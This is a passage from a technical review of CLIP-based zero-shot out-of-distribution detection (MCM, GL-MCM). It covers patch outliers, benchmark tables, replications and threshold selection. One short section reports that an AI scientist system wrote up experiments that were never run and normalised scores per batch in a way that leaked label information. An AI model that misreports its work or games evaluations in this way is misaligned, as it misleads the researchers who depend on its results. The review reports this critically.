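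Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what these outliers contain. The classifiers could recover a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers held more information about the whole image than ordinary patches did. On a dataset of aircraft, classification accuracy was 17.1% from one ordinary patch vector, 79.1% from one outlier, and 87.3% from the class token. They interpret these results as the model reusing uninformative patches to store global information. When they trained models with a few extra vectors for this purpose, called registers, the outliers disappeared.

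OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, also has such outliers, including in ViT-B/16, the size that GL-MCM uses. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outliers in this model to the sixth layer, where fewer than ten neurons produce them. By editing the activity of these neurons, they could move the outliers to any patch, or into an extra vector outside the image. The move left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model relies on the stored information.

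*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) examines how the information gets there. Ma and colleagues followed the affected patches of a DINOv2 model through its layers. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches began to attend unusually strongly to the class token. Their vectors grew sharply in length a few layers later, and the class token began to attend strongly to them only after that. To test whether the first step causes the others, the researchers blocked all attention from patches to the class token. The average length of the affected vectors fell by 76%, and the attention they received from the class token fell by about 60%. The researchers saw broadly similar patterns in a large OpenCLIP model.

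Researchers disagree about what the outliers mainly store. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) split their vectors into separate features and had a vision-language model describe the patches that activated each feature most. The descriptions mostly concerned background structure and texture, while features from registers fell into recognisable semantic categories. The two results may be compatible, because a classifier trained to identify the type of aircraft can use weak information, whereas the descriptions reflect the strongest features. The stronger features probably matter more for L-MCM, because it compares the unmodified vector with text.

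None of these experiments measured L-MCM. The unusual length of the vector does not directly affect it, because cosine similarity divides by length, but the vector's direction could. A background patch that summarises the whole image may match "stretcher" even though the patch contains no stretcher. The verdict would still be correct under the any-ID rule if a stretcher is elsewhere in the photograph. But such a patch largely repeats what the global feature contains, so it would be least useful when an unknown object dominates the image, which is when MCM falls short.

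*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether CLIP's patches match the objects at their own positions. For each annotated object in MS-COCO, it found the patch most similar to the object's name and checked whether that patch lay inside the object's box. With the ordinary patch outputs of ViT-B/16, the patch was inside the box only 19.9% of the time. On average, patches outside the box matched the name slightly better than those inside.

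The last layer's value vectors, which L-MCM starts from, reached 21.8% in the same test. This figure may be too low for L-MCM, since *TraceCLIP* also reports a segmentation test in which the value vectors averaged 26.3% mIoU, against 11.9% for the ordinary outputs. The two tests may have projected the value vectors differently.

The best result in the location test, 65.7%, came from weighting each patch's value vector by the attention it receives from the class token. Because there are several attention heads, this weighting changes the vector's direction, and so its cosine similarity to a class name, by emphasising the parts of the patch that CLIP uses for its global feature. With a single head, it would change only the vector's length. L-MCM drops these weights along with the pooling, so it loses some information about which parts of a patch are worth comparing with text.

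The best-matching patch therefore does not reliably show where the object is. An annotator searching a dataset for stretchers might discard a photograph that contains one if they see only a crop around that patch.

### Other ways to combine the scores

Miyai and colleagues compared GL-MCM with six alternatives on their MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC tests, using ViT-B/16. All but one of these combine a global and a local part:

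- The entropy score uses how evenly the softmax spreads its probability over the names. Low entropy means that one name stands out.
- The variance score measures how much the similarities to the different names vary.
- The cosine score adds the largest raw similarity of the whole image to that of any patch, without softmax.
- The larger-score method uses either MCM or L-MCM, whichever is higher.
- The class-average method assigns each patch to its best name, averages the softmax values of the patches assigned to each name, and keeps the highest average. A further version adds MCM.

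The table gives averages over five OOD collections, in per cent:

| Score | MS-COCO FPR95 | MS-COCO AUROC | Pascal-VOC FPR95 | Pascal-VOC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 80.03 | 76.23 | 55.16 | 90.17 |
| Variance | 80.56 | 75.38 | 44.46 | 91.35 |
| Cosine | 90.86 | 80.11 | 55.16 | 90.17 |
| Larger of MCM and L-MCM | 63.38 | 84.96 | 47.30 | 89.15 |
| Class average | 64.27 | 81.58 | 59.70 | 86.04 |
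| Class average plus MCM | 63.62 | 87.97 | 37.94 | 93.36 |
| GL-MCM | 62.21 | 87.94 | 31.12 | 93.81 |

Entropy and cosine have identical results on Pascal-VOC, which is very unlikely for such different scores and is probably a copying error. The comparison may also be unfair to entropy. The published formula is

S = −[H(p) + maxᵢ H(pᵢ)],

where H(p) is the entropy for the whole image and H(pᵢ) that for patch i. The maximum selects the patch with the highest entropy, which is the one that matches no name in particular. The natural counterpart to L-MCM would use the patch with the lowest entropy. If the experiment followed the formula, its poor result is weak evidence against entropy as such.

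The cosine score had the highest FPR95 on MS-COCO by a wide margin. This agrees with Ming and colleagues' finding that raw similarity is a poor score for whole images. Patches may make the problem worse, because some kinds of patch could be highly similar to all class names.

Taking the larger of the two scores gave results close to those of L-MCM alone, which had an FPR95 of 65.30% on MS-COCO and 48.72% on Pascal-VOC. This is probably because the best of the 196 patches nearly always scores higher than the whole image, as in both photographs in the worked example, so the maximum is nearly always the local score. Adding the scores always uses the global score too, which matters for large objects.

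The choice between the best patch and the class average is less clear. On MS-COCO, the two versions that include MCM have nearly equal AUROCs, 87.94% and 87.97%. On Pascal-VOC, GL-MCM has a clearly lower FPR95, but that test has only 1,000 ID images, so the 50 lowest-scoring ones determine the threshold. Miyai and colleagues attribute GL-MCM's advantage to the low scores that an average includes. Averaging by class also gives little protection against a false match, because if only one patch is assigned to "stretcher", the average for "stretcher" is that patch's score.

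### Temperature and the best patch

The temperature matters more for a maximum over patches than for a single vector. A small calculation suggests why GL-MCM did better on Pascal-VOC at τ = 1 than at τ = 0.01. With four names, suppose that a patch of an unknown object accidentally favours one name by 0.05 over the other three, while a patch of a real stretcher favours "stretcher" by 0.12:

| Lead of the best name | Softmax at τ = 0.01 | Softmax at τ = 1 |
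|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 (accidental match) | 0.980 | 0.259 |
| 0.12 (real match) | 1.000 | 0.273 |

At τ = 0.01 the accidental match gets almost the full score, and one such match is likely among 196 patches. Most images would then have nearly the same local score whether or not they contain a known object. At τ = 1 the accidental match gains less than half as much as the real one, so the maximum still distinguishes them.

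### Weighting patches by certainty

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an AI system that takes a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness, and writes a new paper about an improvement. The system tried to improve GL-MCM by replacing the maximum, which uses only the single best patch, with a combination that gives more weight to low-entropy patches. In one version of its paper, the reported FPR95 fell from 34.95% to 29.75% and AUROC rose from 91.29% to 91.88%.

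The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. According to a review of that version, the evaluation used 100 images per dataset, which gives a rate of 35% a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. The system's developers also checked the generated GL-MCM paper against its code and found that the paper described additional experiments that were never run.

They report another failure that anyone designing a score for this task could repeat. While trying to improve GL-MCM, the system often normalised scores within each batch of images. Standard test code loads ID and OOD images in separate batches, so this normalisation can leak information about the labels into the score. That information would not exist in real use, where known and unknown images arrive together.

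## What do tests on mixed images show?

Miyai and colleagues built two sets of ID photographs to test whether GL-MCM finds a known object among unknown ones. Every photograph contains both known and unknown objects.

### Two sets of mixed photographs

The larger set has 5,000 MS-COCO photographs, 60 ID classes and 20 OOD classes. Miyai and colleagues mostly kept related classes together. All vehicles, kitchen appliances and personal accessories such as handbags are OOD, while animals, food, sports equipment and electronics are ID. They also made "person" and "potted plant" OOD because both are common in the OOD collections. If "person" were an ID class, any image in those collections that showed a person would be wrongly labelled OOD.

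The smaller set has 1,000 photographs from Pascal-VOC. Its 14 ID classes include "aeroplane", "bottle", "dog", "horse", "sofa" and "train". The six OOD classes are "person", "car", "bus", "cat", "chair" and "potted plant". Some closely related classes are therefore on opposite sides of the split, such as "dog" and "cat" or "sofa" and "chair".

In both sets, each photograph shows exactly one ID class beside at least one OOD class, so the any-ID rule accepts them all.

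Both tests take OOD photographs from the same four collections: the iNaturalist plants, the SUN scenes, Textures, and a part of ImageNet-22K (a much larger relative of ImageNet) that excludes the ID classes. Miyai and colleagues worried that these would be too easy because each picture belongs to a single category, so they added a fifth collection of everyday scenes to each test. The COCO test uses 4,000 Pascal-VOC photographs of people, vehicles and potted plants, and the VOC test uses 1,000 COCO photographs without any of the 14 ID classes.

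### Results with ViT-B/16

These are the averages over the five OOD collections, in per cent:

| Score | COCO FPR95 | COCO AUROC | VOC FPR95 | VOC AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 73.96 | 85.55 | 38.88 | 92.86 |
| L-MCM | 65.30 | 83.74 | 48.72 | 88.08 |
| GL-MCM | 62.21 | 87.94 | 31.12 | 93.81 |

GL-MCM has the best average in every column. L-MCM has a lower FPR95 than MCM on COCO but also a lower AUROC. This is possible because FPR95 depends on the ID photographs with the lowest scores. On COCO these are probably the ones with small known objects, which the local score helps most. AUROC compares all pairs of photographs, and L-MCM scores many Textures pictures far too high. Without Textures, L-MCM's average AUROC on COCO would be 86.0%, slightly above MCM's 85.3%.

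On VOC, L-MCM does worse than MCM on both measures. Object size may be the reason, since VOC's ID classes include large objects such as trains, horses and sofas, while COCO's include small ones such as forks, remote controls and toothbrushes. The gap is widest on ImageNet, where photographs usually centre on one object. L-MCM's average FPR95 there is 73.59%, against 42.74% for MCM. Miyai and colleagues don't break their results down by object size, so this explanation is untested.

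The averages hide large differences between the OOD collections. For COCO, the FPR95 figures are:

| OOD collection | MCM | L-MCM | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 64.42 | 41.80 | 34.72 |
| SUN | 84.18 | 51.52 | 61.96 |
| Textures | 65.10 | 85.68 | 72.08 |
| ImageNet-22K | 78.50 | 75.50 | 70.66 |
| Pascal-VOC | 77.62 | 72.02 | 71.62 |

Most of GL-MCM's average gain over MCM comes from the plant images and the SUN scenes, where it lowers FPR95 by 29.7 and 22.2 points. Over the other three collections, average FPR95 falls only from 73.7% to 71.5%, and on Textures GL-MCM is seven points worse than MCM. On SUN, it is ten points worse than the local score alone.

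### How demanding the tests are

Even with GL-MCM, a threshold that accepts 95% of the mixed COCO photographs also accepts more than three in five OOD photographs. In the earlier example of 100,000 scraped photographs, 1,000 of them wanted, GL-MCM would keep about 61,600 unwanted photographs and MCM about 73,200 with thresholds set this way. GL-MCM would save the annotators some work, but they would still have to look at most of the photographs.

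Most of the OOD collections are also easier to distinguish from COCO than a real set of scraped photographs would be. A close-up of a plant or a picture of a woven pattern differs from an everyday COCO scene in style and composition as well as in objects. Only the COCO and Pascal-VOC pairing has the same kind of scene in both datasets. GL-MCM lowers FPR95 by 6.0 points when COCO is ID and VOC is OOD, and by 10.2 points, from 54.50% to 44.30%, when the roles are reversed.

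The first of these two figures may understate the gain. Pascal-VOC has annotations for only 11 of the 60 ID classes in the COCO test. The other 49 include traffic lights, benches, cups and books, so researchers can't use VOC's labels to exclude photographs of them. A street scene with a car and a traffic light counts as ID if it comes from COCO but may count as OOD if it comes from VOC, in which case a detector is penalised for finding the traffic light. The reverse pairing doesn't have this problem, because COCO has annotations for all 14 ID classes in the VOC test.

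A stricter test could take both the ID and OOD images from COCO. Photographs of people with dogs would be ID, and photographs of people without any of the 60 ID classes would be OOD. The two sets would then differ much less in style, and the detector would have to find the dog to tell them apart.

These tests count every mixed image as ID. A detector that followed the all-ID rule perfectly would give all 6,000 ID photographs low scores, so its threshold would have to drop until it accepted nearly everything, and its results would make it look useless. The tests also don't measure how well a detector follows the dominant-object rule, because a photograph counts as ID whether the known object fills most of it or only a corner.

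The tests also lack a comparison set of images that contain the same COCO classes but no unknown objects. Objects in everyday scenes are often small, blurred or partly hidden, so the unknown objects beside them may not be the main reason for the high error rates.

### ResNet-50

With the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the averages are:

| Score | COCO FPR95 | COCO AUROC | VOC FPR95 | VOC AUROC |
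|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 76.77 | 83.96 | 42.88 | 91.95 |
| L-MCM | 60.00 | 85.97 | 36.44 | 93.96 |
| GL-MCM | 62.86 | 87.64 | 25.82 | 95.37 |

On COCO, the local score alone (L-MCM) now has the lowest FPR95. Its FPR95 is lower than GL-MCM's on every collection except SUN, although GL-MCM has the higher AUROC on all five. A user who must not miss many known objects might therefore prefer L-MCM with this model, at least for scenes like those in COCO.

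MCM works slightly better with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50, but L-MCM works better with ResNet-50 on both test sets. ResNet-50 has fewer patches that could produce a false match, and its local features are more closely tied to the global feature. These results can't show which difference matters more, because the models differ in both.

### Does contamination explain the weakness on Textures?

*In or Out?* found ID objects in a quarter of Textures pictures, counting ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID. The share must be lower for the COCO test's 60 ID classes, but it isn't zero, because "zebra" is one of them and zebras appear in some of the "striped" pictures. GL-MCM should accept these pictures under the any-ID rule, but the evaluation counts that as an error.

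Such pictures may plausibly explain part of GL-MCM's poor result. The VOC test gives this some support. "Zebra" is not on the VOC list, and in that test GL-MCM does better than MCM on Textures, with an FPR95 of 43.00% against 51.70%.

However, contamination can't explain most of the error of either GL-MCM or MCM. Even if a quarter of the pictures showed an ID object and GL-MCM accepted all of them, it would still have to accept about 63% of the remaining pictures to reach its FPR95 of 72.08% on COCO. Contamination could account for the seven-point gap between the two methods.

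The ResNet-50 results also suggest another cause. L-MCM's FPR95 on COCO is 44.56% with ResNet-50 and 85.68% with ViT-B/16, using the same Textures pictures and labels. Contamination is the same for both, so the 41-point difference must come from the models. A more likely explanation than contamination is that ViT-B/16 falsely matches patterns in its patches to class names. Repeating the test without the pictures that show ID objects would measure how much contamination adds.

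### Photographs with several known classes

Miyai and colleagues limited the main tests to one ID class per photograph because they expected photographs with several ID classes to be easier. They checked this with another set of COCO photographs, each showing several ID classes along with OOD objects. This set uses 58 ID classes and leaves out "baseball bat" and "scissors".

| Model and score | One ID class, FPR95 | Several ID classes, FPR95 |
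|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, MCM | 73.96 | 62.30 |
| ViT-B/16, L-MCM | 65.30 | 47.31 |
| ViT-B/16, GL-MCM | 62.21 | 45.02 |
| ResNet-50, MCM | 76.77 | 48.21 |
| ResNet-50, L-MCM | 60.00 | 47.53 |
| ResNet-50, GL-MCM | 62.86 | 34.41 |

Every score does better on images with several known classes. This fits the calculation that a second matching name barely lowers the MCM score at τ = 1. For the local score, each additional known object adds another chance of a clear match. The known objects may also take up more of the picture in this set.

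The improvement depends on which classes the user lists. If the list includes cups, spoons and bowls, a kitchen scene may contain all three, which gives a detector several chances to find a known object. A user looking only for stretchers will rarely have this advantage, so the results with one ID class are the better guide to that kind of search.

### Pasted objects

For a further experiment, Multi-ImageNet, Miyai and colleagues made 50,000 collages, each showing an ImageNet object surrounded by three objects from ImageNet-O, a collection of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. They tested whether detectors could tell these collages from the iNaturalist plants and the SUN scenes.

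The experiment included classifiers trained on ImageNet, which the COCO and VOC tests do not. Two scores turned these classifiers into detectors: the probability of the top answer, and the energy score, which combines the outputs for all classes. With Vision Transformers, the results were:

| Detector | iNaturalist FPR95 | iNaturalist AUROC | SUN FPR95 | SUN AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, top probability | 87.14 | 68.17 | 96.65 | 40.35 |
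| Trained classifier, energy | 85.57 | 65.57 | 93.83 | 36.31 |
| CLIP, MCM | 57.21 | 81.27 | 63.51 | 76.16 |
| CLIP, GL-MCM | 19.66 | 93.96 | 37.09 | 86.89 |

On SUN, the trained classifier's AUROC was below 50%, so it usually scored a scene without a known object higher than a collage with one. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to its training on photographs of single objects. But all the ID pictures were collages and all the OOD pictures were ordinary photographs, so the classifier may have been reacting to the unusual layout, and it might do better on natural photographs that mix known and unknown objects.

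Comparing MCM with GL-MCM is more informative because Miyai and colleagues also tested both on ordinary ImageNet photographs against the same two OOD collections, so the main difference between the two tests is the pasted objects. With those objects added, MCM's FPR95 rises from 30.91% to 57.21% on iNaturalist and from 37.59% to 63.51% on SUN, or about 26 points each time. GL-MCM's rises by only 4.5 and 6.7 points. This is the most direct evidence that the local score reduces errors caused by unknown objects in the same picture.

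The collages may be easier than they look, however. *In or Out?* found ImageNet objects in 20.2% of ImageNet-O pictures. If Miyai and colleagues pasted whole pictures, and these shares are independent, about half of the collages would contain at least one extra ID object:

1 − 0.798³ ≈ 49%.

The ID labels would still be correct under the any-ID rule, but those collages would contain more than one known object for GL-MCM to find. Making room for the pasted objects may also shrink the original object, and its smaller size could explain part of MCM's loss.

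### Which photographs the local score recovers

In Miyai and colleagues' analysis with fixed thresholds, GL-MCM accepted 3,817 of the 5,000 COCO photographs (76%), 570 more than MCM, which accepted 65%. Four classes account for 278 of the additional photographs. Traffic lights and cats gained the most, followed by dogs (from 152 photographs to 197) and bottles (from 77 to 109).

Traffic lights are small and usually appear with cars, which are OOD here. Cats and dogs are larger, but they also appear with unknown objects. Each photograph shows only one ID class, so a cat can't be lying on a bed or a couch, which are also ID classes. It must appear with an OOD object such as a person, a suitcase or a sink.

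GL-MCM accepted more photographs of traffic lights and cats than MCM did, and no fewer in any other class. It still rejected 1,183 photographs, almost a quarter of the set. That would be a serious loss for a team collecting images of a rare class. A lower threshold would recover some of these photographs but also let in more unwanted images.

### Results on ImageNet

On the four standard OOD datasets for ImageNet, MCM with ViT-B/16 has an average FPR95 of 42.74% and an AUROC of 90.77%. GL-MCM improves these to 35.25% and 91.51% when the local score has half the weight of the global one. With equal weights, its FPR95 is 35.47% and its AUROC is 90.83%, barely above MCM's.

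Miyai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower FPR95. A distinctive detail can help identify an object even when nothing else is in the picture, and some supposedly single-object photographs also contain people or other unknown objects. Their results don't separate the two effects.

FPR95 improves most on the iNaturalist plant images, falling from 30.91% to 17.42% at half weight. These images contain very few ImageNet objects, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gain. On Places, FPR95 falls from 44.69% to 37.62%, but contamination makes this drop much harder to interpret.

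GL-MCM also compares well with detectors that need training data. Using only the class names, it gets results close to those of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, which had an average FPR95 of 35.92% and an AUROC of 92.26% with the energy score.

### Replications by other groups

Miyai and colleagues released their code and image sets, so others could easily repeat the tests. In *SeTAR*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reran MCM and GL-MCM as baselines for a method that simplifies CLIP's weight matrices. They set aside 94 of the 1,000 VOC photographs to tune their own method and tested on the other 906. Over the original five OOD collections, their FPR95 figures average 38.2% for MCM and 30.1% for GL-MCM, within about a percentage point of the original results. They also reproduced the ImageNet result, with 43.09% for MCM and 35.29% for GL-MCM.

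*SeTAR* gives a slightly different formula for the local score. It takes the best patch value for each class name and then applies softmax to those values, which can come from different patches. Miyai and colleagues apply softmax within each patch before choosing the best one. The results agree so closely that either the order matters little at τ = 1 or the code in *SeTAR* follows the original formula.

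Li and colleagues also tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. This table gives the average FPR95, with Places added to the VOC test as a sixth OOD collection:

| Model and score | ImageNet | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, MCM | 43.09 | 37.24 |
| ViT-B/16, GL-MCM | 35.29 | 29.44 |
| ViT-L/14, MCM | 37.19 | 52.21 |
| ViT-L/14, GL-MCM | 40.65 | 43.96 |

With the larger model, GL-MCM is still about eight points better than MCM on the mixed photographs in VOC, but it is now worse than MCM on the ordinary ones in ImageNet. With either score, the larger model also does about 15 points worse on VOC than the smaller one, so a bigger CLIP model doesn't necessarily handle mixed images better.

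More recent papers add less independent evidence than they appear to. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 40.20% for MCM on VOC with ViT-B/16, three points higher than in *SeTAR*. Its GL-MCM results, however, match those in *SeTAR* to the last digit on all six OOD collections, so they probably come from the same run. The gap between MCM and GL-MCM is then 10.8 points in *Mysteries of the Deep*, but 7.8 points in *SeTAR*, where one group produced both results.

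*Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) reprints both of these VOC results. It also reports a new run of GL-MCM on ImageNet-100, a version of the test with 100 ID classes, with an average FPR95 of 30.95%. The difference from MCM, at 32.58%, is 1.6 points, much smaller than on the full ImageNet. Some of it may reflect differences in set-up, because the MCM figure comes from another paper.

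De la Jara and colleagues also say COCO is the hardest OOD collection for the VOC test because it shares object categories with the ID classes. This contradicts Miyai and colleagues' description, in which they removed photographs with any of the 14 ID classes. The remaining photographs can show cats, chairs and cars, which are also Pascal-VOC classes but count as OOD in this test. Similar scenes could explain the difficulty without any error in the labels.

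GL-MCM also has an advantage on unknown classes that resemble known ones. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that it lowers FPR95 from 79.69% to 74.35% on NINCO and from 90.47% to 87.42% on SSB-hard. Li and colleagues found a similar improvement on SSB-hard, from 89.28% to 85.62%. But with error rates this high, neither detector is of much practical use on such classes.

None of these three papers repeats the test on the 5,000 COCO photographs, so the only evidence from this larger and harder set of mixed images comes from the group that developed GL-MCM.

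## Can a user choose the rule and the threshold without labelled images?

A GL-MCM user has to choose the weight λ of the local score and the threshold γ. Miyai and colleagues present λ as the way to decide which images count as ID. They set γ with labelled images, which a zero-shot user doesn't have.

### What changing λ does

Miyai and colleagues tried several values of λ and concluded that 1 suits the mixed COCO photographs and 0.5 suits ImageNet, where one object usually dominates. On their code page, they also recommend 0.5 for ordinary zero-shot OOD detection.

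On ImageNet, λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 have almost the same average FPR95, and average AUROC is only 0.7 points higher with λ = 0.5. About 70% of that gain comes from Textures, where AUROC rises from 83.63% to 85.54%. On the iNaturalist plants, λ = 1 is better, with an FPR95 of 15.18% against 17.46%. Both comparisons use the same ID images, so the best λ depends on the OOD images as well as on how prominent the known objects are.

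Someone who can't tune λ can use either value as a reasonable default. But the averages are weak evidence that λ lets users choose a rule, because they don't show which ID photographs the detector gains or loses.

Miyai and colleagues support the claim of control with two ImageNet photographs. One shows a cradle that takes up only part of the scene, and the other a large jacamar, a tropical bird. MCM wrongly rejects the cradle, L-MCM wrongly rejects the jacamar, and GL-MCM accepts both. The order of their GL-MCM scores reverses between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. If G and L are the global and local scores, the two photographs tie at

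λ* = (G_jacamar − G_cradle) / (L_cradle − L_jacamar).

The reversal means that λ* lies between 0.5 and 1. Below it the jacamar scores higher, and above it the cradle does.

So λ can change which of two photographs scores higher, but in this example it doesn't change whether the detector accepts either one. A user who wanted to accept only photographs dominated by a known object would need a threshold between the two scores, and Miyai and colleagues don't test how well such a threshold would work on other photographs. Researchers could test this better by using COCO's object outlines to sort the mixed photographs by how much of the picture the known object covers, then measuring how many the detector accepts at each size and each λ.

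### Why no value of λ gives the all-ID rule

Both parts of the GL-MCM score compare the photograph only with ID names, so neither measures whether something else is present. Suppose the list has 60 names, including "dog" but not "mug", and there are three photographs. In the first, a large dog has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.18 to every other name. The second shows the same dog with a small mug, which has a similarity of 0.18 to all 60 names and takes 5% of the pooling weight. The dog and mug regions have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, as in the earlier stretcher example. The third shows only a blurred dog, whose similarity to "dog" is just 0.08 higher than its similarity to the other names.

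| Photograph | All-ID verdict | MCM | L-MCM | GL-MCM, λ = 0.5 | GL-MCM, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dog | Accept | 0.01875 | 0.01875 | 0.02813 | 0.03750 |
| Large dog and small mug | Reject | 0.01869 | 0.01875 | 0.02807 | 0.03744 |
| Blurred dog | Accept | 0.01803 | 0.01803 | 0.02704 | 0.03606 |

The mug hardly lowers the global score and leaves the local score unchanged, because the highest-scoring patch is still on the dog. The blurred dog has lower global and local scores than the dog with the mug, so its combined score is lower for any positive λ. Any threshold that accepts the blurred dog therefore accepts the photograph with the mug, which violates the all-ID rule.

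An unknown object can raise the score, for example if a patch of a fox matches "dog" more strongly than any patch of the dog does.

Both λ and the threshold can change how prominent a known object must be to be accepted. In the earlier stretcher example, lowering the MCM threshold from 0.0178 to 0.0171 would accept the stretcher at about 20% of the pooling weight instead of 48%, but it would also let in more unwanted images. The local score recovers small objects while letting in fewer unwanted images than lowering the MCM threshold would.

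A user also can't set λ and γ separately. Miyai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0358 for λ = 1 in their analysis of COCO. With the same threshold and λ = 0.5, the detector would reject even the large dog alone, which scores 0.02813.

### Why a published threshold does not transfer

Copying an existing threshold is the simplest way to get one without labels, but it can fail when the number of names changes. The MCM threshold of 0.0178 was for 60 names. With ten names, the largest softmax value is never below 0.1, so the same threshold would accept every image. With 1,000 names, even a lead of 0.12 gives a score of 0.0011, so the detector would reject almost every image.

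Multiplying the threshold by 60 and dividing by the new number of names corrects for the length of the list, but not for its content. A beagle resembles every breed on a list of dog breeds, so its best match outscores the others by less than it would on a list of unrelated objects. The right threshold also depends on the images. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold assumes stable scores, but the scale of the scores and the gap between ID and OOD images can both vary between settings.

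### Labelling a small sample

A user who can label a few ID images no longer meets the strict definition of zero-shot detection, but needs far fewer images than training would take. Suppose someone draws 45 ID images at random and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The chance that none of the 45 belongs to the lowest-scoring 5% of all ID images is

0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 10%.

If the threshold is the lowest score among 45 ID images, it will accept at least 95% of future ID images with about 90% probability. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives the general rule that if the threshold is the l-th lowest of v scores, the share of ID images it rejects follows a Beta(l, v + 1 − l) distribution. With 77 images, the second-lowest score gives the same guarantee as the lowest of 45, and a single odd photograph no longer determines the threshold.

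A user can't tell from ID images alone how many OOD images the threshold accepts. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) states that ID data are enough to control how often a detector rejects ID images, but that balancing this error against accepting OOD images would also require known OOD data.

One random sample of scraped photographs can provide both the ID images for setting the threshold and the OOD images for estimating the false positive rate. If 5% of the photographs are ID, a team has to look at about 900 to find 45 ID images, and can use the other 855 to estimate the false positive rate. The standard error of that estimate is at most 1 / (2√n), by the formula that Rozumnyi and colleagues use for benchmark sizes, or 1.7 percentage points here. If only 1% are ID, finding 45 takes about 4,500 photographs. Taking the 45 from the detector's highest-scoring results would be quicker but would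 leave out the difficult images that should determine the threshold.

Setting the threshold on images from another source is also risky. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training images to set thresholds meant to reject 10% of ID images. Across 96 settings, the detectors rejected an average of 19.4% of the ID images in the test data. Thresholds set on held-out images from the test data rejected 10.0%. Similarly, a threshold set on catalogue pictures of stretchers might be too strict for stretchers in hospital corridors.

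A system can collect labels while in use. *ASAT* (2025) uses human feedback to update both the score and the threshold. At each step, it computes an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate and picks a threshold that keeps this bound below a limit the user sets. This method suits a guard with a person available to give feedback better than a one-off search for images.

### Estimating the threshold from unlabelled scores

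Several recent methods use no labels at all. They assume that the scores form two groups, a low one for OOD images and a high one for ID images, and look for the cut between them. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses Otsu's method, which comes from image processing. For each possible threshold γ it computes

ω₀(γ) σ₀²(γ) + ω₁(γ) σ₁²(γ),

where ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of images below and above γ, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of their scores. The γ with the smallest total becomes the threshold. *TTL* (2026) gives a variant without the weights ω₀ and ω₁.

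In *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to CLIP's MCM score, estimating the threshold from the 512 most recent images. They compared the estimated threshold with fixed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on six ID datasets, including pets, cars and food. They used τ = 0.01 because at τ = 1 the scores would be too close together for such thresholds. Their measure combined the share of ID images that CLIP accepted and classified correctly with the share of OOD images that it rejected. On average, the estimated threshold did better than every fixed one.

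Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a different CLIP score in *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs* and also found that results depended heavily on the fixed threshold. Their estimated threshold came close to the best fixed one without a search.

These results are encouraging, but the test streams contained a far larger share of ID images than a scraped collection does. OOD images made up at most 75% of the stream in Cao and colleagues' tests and at most 70% in Zhu and colleagues' tests. With ImageNet as ID, the proportion of OOD images that the frozen CLIP model with MCM wrongly accepted rose from 15.3% when they made up a quarter of the stream to 17.6% at a half and 20.4% at three quarters.

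The error may grow much further when few images are ID. Suppose that ID and OOD scores follow normal distributions of equal width, with the ID average three standard deviations higher. This gives an AUROC of about 98%, better than GL-MCM achieves on any of the mixed COCO tests. If half of the images are ID, Otsu's method puts the threshold midway between the averages and accepts 7% of OOD images. If only 5% are ID, it puts the threshold among the OOD scores and accepts about 37% of OOD images, because splitting the large group reduces the variance more than separating the small one. The variant without weights accepts about 60%.

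The method also splits the images into two groups when there is only one. On a stream of only ImageNet photographs, CLIP accepted and correctly classified 47.68%, compared with 53.38% of the ID photographs on a stream that was half OOD. To address this, Cao and colleagues trained a small separate detector during use and fed it artificial noise images so that it always had some OOD examples. This raised the share of photographs accepted and correctly classified on the all-ID stream to 63.96%.

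A batch with no ID photographs is more likely in a search for a rare class. If 1% of photographs are ID, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a threshold computed for that batch would still accept some of its photographs as ID. A queue of 512 lowers the chance to 0.6%.

Mixed images add another difficulty, which neither Cao and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues test. Photographs dominated by a known object may form the high-scoring group, while those with a small known object score closer to the OOD images. The lowest-variance cut could then fall between these two kinds of ID photograph. The user would get something like the dominant-object rule without choosing it, and has no setting to make the method accept 95% of ID images instead.

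More unlabelled images can't fully solve this. Balachandran proves that a change in the ID images and an influx of OOD images can produce exactly the same scores. A low-scoring group might be stretchers photographed from unusual angles or might be hospital beds, and only a label can settle which. Any method without labels has to treat the two cases alike. If it may reject at most a share α of ID images, and a share π of the stream is OOD, then in the worst case it can detect no more than

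α / [π + α(1 − π)]

of the OOD images. With α = 10% and π = 5%, the limit is 69%. At π = 95%, the same formula gives 10.5%, hardly more than rejecting a tenth of all images at random. Real OOD images are usually easier to tell apart than in this worst case, but a user without labels can't check how much easier.

### How many accepted images are wanted?

Even a well-chosen threshold can leave a collection made up mostly of unwanted images. The share of accepted images that are ID, called precision, depends on the base rate p, the share of ID images in the pool:

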